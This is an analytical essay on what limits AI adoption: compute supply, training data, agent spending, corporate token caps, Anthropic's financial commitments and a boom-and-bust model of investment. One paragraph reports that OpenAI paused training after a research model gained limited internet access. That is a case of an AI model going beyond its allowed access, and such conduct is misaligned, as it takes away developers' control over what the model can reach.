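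More chips help less if developers run out of new training data. Training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, and Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether enough data will be available after 2030. Developers can filter their existing data more carefully, but Cunningham and colleagues think the gain is mostly one-off. They also cite work suggesting that most algorithmic progress helps models learn more from the same data. If so, a data shortage would matter less.

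Practice environments may be easier to expand. Developers need tasks, software in which models can attempt them, and a reliable way to score the results. AI could help produce all three. But extra compute would help less with work that is hard to score, such as marketing, than with programming.

Time is another limit. If an experiment takes three weeks to give a clear result, a researcher with more chips can run several experiments at once, but still has to wait three weeks before starting one that depends on that result.

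Political opposition can also delay training by stopping the construction of data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and of projects worth $85 billion over three years. The $85 billion is small compared with annual investment of nearly $1 trillion, but cancellations could matter more if the opposition spreads.

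A developer may also stop training because continuing is unsafe. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and said it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Models learning to use the web presumably have to practise on copies of websites.

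An eleven-day pause in training is too short to have much effect on adoption. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by about 5% in eleven days. A six-month pause would have a much larger effect, because compute would normally more than double in that time. Customers could keep using finished models during either pause, as long as the safety problem did not affect those models too.

### What slower training would delay

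Slower training delays uses that need new abilities, such as an editor that improves with feedback, but has far less effect where existing models are good enough. Bengio and colleagues report that programmers widely adopted coding assistants within one to four years of release. In healthcare, systems that match human diagnosis in research often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration and training doctors, which can proceed without a larger training run.

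A delay affects fast adopters first. In an invented example, current models could support 60 uses at each of two companies, and each company has adopted 20. The next models were due in one year but arrive in two and a half. An insurer that adopts 10 more uses a year still has 15 left when they arrive, so the delay hasn't slowed it. A start-up that adopts 40 a year runs out after one year and has to wait 18 months for the new models.

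Better models also help with uses that were already possible, because their output needs less checking and they can do more of the integration work. Slower training would reduce this help, so even the insurer might adopt its next 10 uses a little more slowly.

Falling prices depend less on the largest training runs. Developers can use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a more capable one, to reproduce much of that model's ability at a far lower cost. A developer that could not afford a larger flagship model could still use distillation to lower the price of the abilities its models already have.

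## How do the two kinds of constraint affect each other?

Easier products and cheaper models attract more use, and that use takes up chips. If chips run short, firms may put off redesigning their work around AI. If they put it off for long, the companies building data centres lose revenue they expected.

Even without these effects, removing only one constraint can achieve very little. In an invented example, people want 40 trillion tokens a day and providers can serve 50 trillion. The table shows the resulting use, in trillions of tokens a day.

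| | Capacity stays at 50 | Capacity doubles to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand stays at 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Demand doubles to 80 | 50 | 80 |

Doubling capacity alone doesn't increase use, and doubling demand alone raises it by only a quarter before the chips run out, but doubling both doubles use. Someone who saw only capacity double might conclude that chips don't matter, and then be surprised when a chip shortage limits the next good product.

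### How much compute agents could absorb

Anthropic's filing for its share listing gives some idea of how much more AI people use once they have an agent. Business users of Claude who did not use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). The top 5% of those who did use it spent roughly 20 times as much. This exaggerates the agent's effect because it compares the average user with the heaviest ones.

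Most firms are far below this level. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports AI spending by the American customers of Ramp, which provides company payment cards. In October, the median firm spent $16.32 per employee, firms in the top 10% spent $801, and those in the top 1% spent about $10,200. The median firm would have to spend about 50 times as much to match the top 10%, and Ramp's customers are already keener on technology than most firms.

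OpenAI's researchers use far more still. If a million people used agents as heavily as they do, at $2,400 per working day, the yearly bill at list prices would be:

*$2,400 × 250 days × 1,000,000 workers = $600 billion*

A million people is well under 1% of American workers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $68 billion a year. These workers would spend $600 billion a year, nearly nine times as much as all of Anthropic's customers do now. Even if all AI developers together earned three times as much as Anthropic, their revenue would be only about a third of that $600 billion.

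The calculation shows how much agents could use at the extreme and is not a forecast. List prices are far above the cost of running the models. *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion serving tokens to customers. At that ratio, serving the million workers would cost about $90 billion, though OpenAI's costs may differ.

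AI researchers are also unusually well placed to use agents. *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (Blake, 2026) reports that Apple cut some engineers' daily AI allowance from $300 to $200 in October. If a million people each spent the full $200 every working day, the total would be $50 billion a year, a twelfth of the original figure.

OpenAI's use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month, Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. If that continued for another year, each researcher would be using almost $10 million worth a day, so the growth has to slow soon.

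Elsewhere, the hours people work may already limit demand. If businesses' agents worked around the clock, each day would account for about 14% of a week's tokens. In Ramp's data, Sunday's share fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card payments. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, concludes that employees still start and supervise most of the work.

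Agents may have done more on Sundays even though Sunday's share of use fell. If total use had tripled, Sunday use would still have almost doubled. Daily figures also don't show whether agents work through the night on weekdays. But they are a good reason not to assume that every new user will soon have agents running all week.

Customer service could avoid this limit, because a chatbot can answer a customer without an employee starting each conversation. Customer service's share of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, while engineering accounted for 72%. Kharazian expects much of this work to go to cheaper, faster models, so it may need less compute than its growth suggests.

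### Whether scarce compute slows integration

Redesigning work around AI takes money and staff time up front, so a firm needs to know it can afford the AI afterwards. In an invented example, an insurer spends $1 million redesigning its claims process. The new process saves $900,000 of staff time a year and uses $300,000 of tokens, so the project pays for itself in 20 months. If the token bill doubles, that takes 40 months. An unreliable AI service also lengthens the payback period, because the insurer has to keep people who can handle claims the old way.

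By June 2026, several large companies were limiting employees' use of AI. Some had previously encouraged "tokenmaxxing", in which staff competed to use the most tokens. According to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026), AT&T restricted some employees' access to the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and Meta was reportedly cutting back on outside AI tools. Agents had tripled companies' AI bills even though the price per token had fallen sharply.

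Public bodies and cloud companies also limited their use of AI. The US Army brought back token limits after soldiers used up their allowances faster than expected, according to *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage* (Hale, July 2026). Even Microsoft, which owns some of the world's largest data centres, limited its own engineers' use in August, according to *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'* (Moore, 2026).

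Citi is the clearest example of a link between a provider's pricing and a cutback. The bank moved from flat subscriptions to paying by use in June, and on 24 June it switched off Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 for its employees. In an internal email, it blamed these models for most of the increase in consumption, according to 404 Media reporting relayed in Lucas Nolan's *Major Companies Throttle Employee AI Access as Costs Exceed Budgets* (2026). Staff could still use cheaper models. Providers have good reasons to charge heavy users more even when chips are plentiful, so the episode shows the effect of price more clearly than that of scarcity.

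High prices and disappointing results are hard to separate as reasons for limiting AI use. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Uber limited each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month soon after an executive said AI was not bringing clear productivity gains to match its cost. The executive might have been satisfied with the same gains at half the price. Uber's limit is about 90 times what the median firm on Ramp spends per employee, so it would not affect most firms.

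Some of the lost use was probably worthless, since a leaderboard that ranks people by tokens used rewards waste. But limits can also stop useful learning. At the software company that doubled its engineers' output, most of the gain from AI built up as engineers kept using it. A firm that capped its staff's AI use in their second month might miss the gains they could have made by the tenth.

Cost pressure can also lead companies to integrate several models. Blake reports that AT&T cut the cost of advanced AI tasks by up to 56% by sending each request to the cheapest suitable model. The company wants open models to handle 60% to 70% of its requests, up from 40%. Using a mix of models takes engineering work, but it leaves AT&T less exposed to any one provider's prices.

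These cases are good evidence that cost reduces heavy use. The evidence that a shortage of compute stops firms from redesigning their work is much weaker, because none of the reports describes a company abandoning a redesign for that reason.

### Anthropic's commitments and its customers' freedom to leave

Anthropic's spending commitments far exceed the business its customers have committed to. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's amended filing of 2 November disclosed about $895.4 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure. Kahn reports that customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future business by June, and that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

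Scarcity is one reason for such long commitments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic used $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts in the third quarter, at significantly higher prices than it pays under multi-year deals. The quarter's operating loss also included $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations, without which Anthropic would have made a profit. A developer can therefore sign early and risk having too much compute, or wait and pay higher prices for whatever is left.

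The total is less alarming when spread over time. A further amendment on 10 November raised it to $900.9 billion, with some payments stretching to 2045. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion is expected by the end of 2030. The second figure averages about $106 billion a year, 57% more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Revenue grew 47% in that quarter, and would reach $106 billion a year after a little more than one further quarter of such growth, though Anthropic also has salaries and other costs to pay.

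The commitments include $213.8 billion that Anthropic can terminate or owes only under certain conditions, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes another $150–175 billion in expected compute payments.

Anthropic could survive a bad year, because at the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice the amount due in the following 12 months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the company had spent very little of the money it had raised and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of the year.

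Revenue growth has slowed, though. Anthropic added $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, by SaaStr's calculation. Price cuts and discounts explain about $600 million of that $1.4 billion difference. Spending per employee among Ramp's top 1% of firms also fell after July, but by October it had passed its July peak, so customers had not turned away from AI.

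These customers are a risk because, in Ramp's data, 1% of businesses account for 80% of the spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Kharazian notes that many of them are technology and finance companies backed by venture capital. If investors became more cautious, these customers could lose funding at the same time as the companies building data centres for them.

### How a slow year could cause a later shortage

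If firms took much longer than expected to integrate AI in 2027, developers would earn less than they had forecast and drop chip leases where they could, so chip rents would fall. Lenders would then charge data-centre companies higher interest or stop lending to them, and those companies would order fewer chips. Compute would still be plentiful at first, because the data centres already under construction would open. The drop in orders would start to matter around 2029, when firms might have finished reorganising and want more compute than was available.

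Companies that borrow to buy chips and rent them out, such as CoreWeave, are the most exposed to this. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, argues that they borrowed tens of billions of dollars expecting demand to keep growing extremely fast. He links the fall in their shares to slower AI revenue and rising interest rates. The timing fits, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

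The largest cloud companies can pay for some bad guesses with income from other businesses, such as advertising and online shopping, but they have less room for error than they used to. For 2026, Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). The total is about $740 billion, though not all of it is for AI. The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) that the build-out had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more cash than their businesses brought in.

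A bust would also benefit firms that want to experiment with AI, because the chips would still work and would cost less to rent. An insurer that could not justify its claims project at 2026 prices might go ahead with it after the crash.

### A mathematical model of boom and bust

*Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how investment in a technology can rise and collapse without any outside shock. An "AI winter" is a period when interest in AI and funding for it collapse, as in the 1980s.

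Their model of a single market has three equations. Each gives the change over a short period, and the letters are fixed rates:

*change in supply = b × investment − d × supply*

*change in demand = r × demand × (1 − demand ÷ market size) − α × supply × demand*

*change in investment = α × supply × demand − c × investment*

The term α × supply × demand works like sales. Sales attract investment, which increases supply, and the extra supply uses up demand. As demand falls, sales fall and investment dwindles. Supply then shrinks, which gives demand time to recover.

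With a market size of 100 and Roman and Bertolotti's values for the other rates, supply dies out if α is below 0.001. The market settles down if α is between 0.001 and about 0.005, and goes through booms and busts indefinitely if α is higher.

Roman and Bertolotti then connect ten technologies, each to about five others. The market for a technology grows when demand for its neighbours is higher than its own. They call this "diffusion", which is different from firms starting to use AI regularly. When α is 0.001 and this effect is weak, the connected markets settle down. If the effect is five times as strong, they go through irregular booms and busts that tend to grow until demand collapses to zero.

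This may be because, in their formula for a single market, the level of α at which cycles begin is inversely proportional to market size. A market five times as large therefore becomes unstable at a fifth of the original level, or about 0.001. The formula assumes a fixed market size, so it is only a rough guide to the connected markets. But the result fits their warning that a growing market can make opportunities look limitless and encourage too much investment.

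The model is a poor guide to whether this will happen to AI. Roman and Bertolotti chose the rates to illustrate different kinds of behaviour rather than estimating them from data on AI. They compare the results with trading in non-fungible tokens (NFTs), digital collectibles whose market boomed and crashed. The curves look alike, but many people bought NFTs hoping to resell them, while programmers use AI tokens to get work done.

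For simplicity, the model also uses the same parameter, α, for how fast supply satisfies demand and how strongly sales attract investment. Raising α changes both, so the model does not isolate the effect of overinvestment. In the model, each sale also reduces the remaining demand, whereas a firm that uses more AI often discovers more uses for it.

The model leaves out prices, loans and the years it takes to build a data centre or reorganise a firm. Construction delays would probably make cycles more likely, because companies would keep adding capacity they had ordered during the boom. Roman and Bertolotti say that another AI winter is "not inevitable", and do not predict when one might come. In their irregular cycles, two runs that start almost identically soon diverge, so even a correct model of this kind could not be used to reliably predict the date of a winter.

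### What a fall in chip rents means

Chip rents would fall in a bust, but they can also fall because many new chips have arrived. Tighter credit is harder to recognise because it can move rents in either direction. It may have raised H100 rents, as some analysts suspected, but start-ups that lose their funding may give up the chips they rent, which pushes rents down. The table shows what to expect under each cause of falling rents.

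| What to measure | New supply | Weaker demand | Tighter credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours that customers rent | Rise | Fall | Fall mainly among start-ups and indebted firms |
| Share of installed chips in use | May dip, then recovers | Falls and stays low | Falls where customers have lost funding |
| Orders for new chips | Hold up at first | Fall among most buyers | Fall first among buyers who need loans |
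| Interest rates for data-centre companies | Little change at first | Rise after revenue disappoints | Rise before revenue disappoints |

Prices are much more informative alongside quantities. In Ramp's data, the average price of a token fell 21% over the month to early November, while businesses' spending on tokens in October rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. If that price drop applied to both companies, their customers bought over a quarter more tokens. That looks more like cheaper supply than a collapse in demand. Some customers may have moved to cheaper models, but the most advanced models' share of spending rose slightly, from 67.7% to 69.5%.

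However, better software could have produced all the extra tokens without using more chip-hours, so token sales and the number of idle machines could both have increased. Rental prices alone are not enough to explain why rents fell in late November. An explanation would also require data on how many hours owners of small and large clusters sold that month, how many chips they had switched on, and which customers had cancelled because they lost funding.
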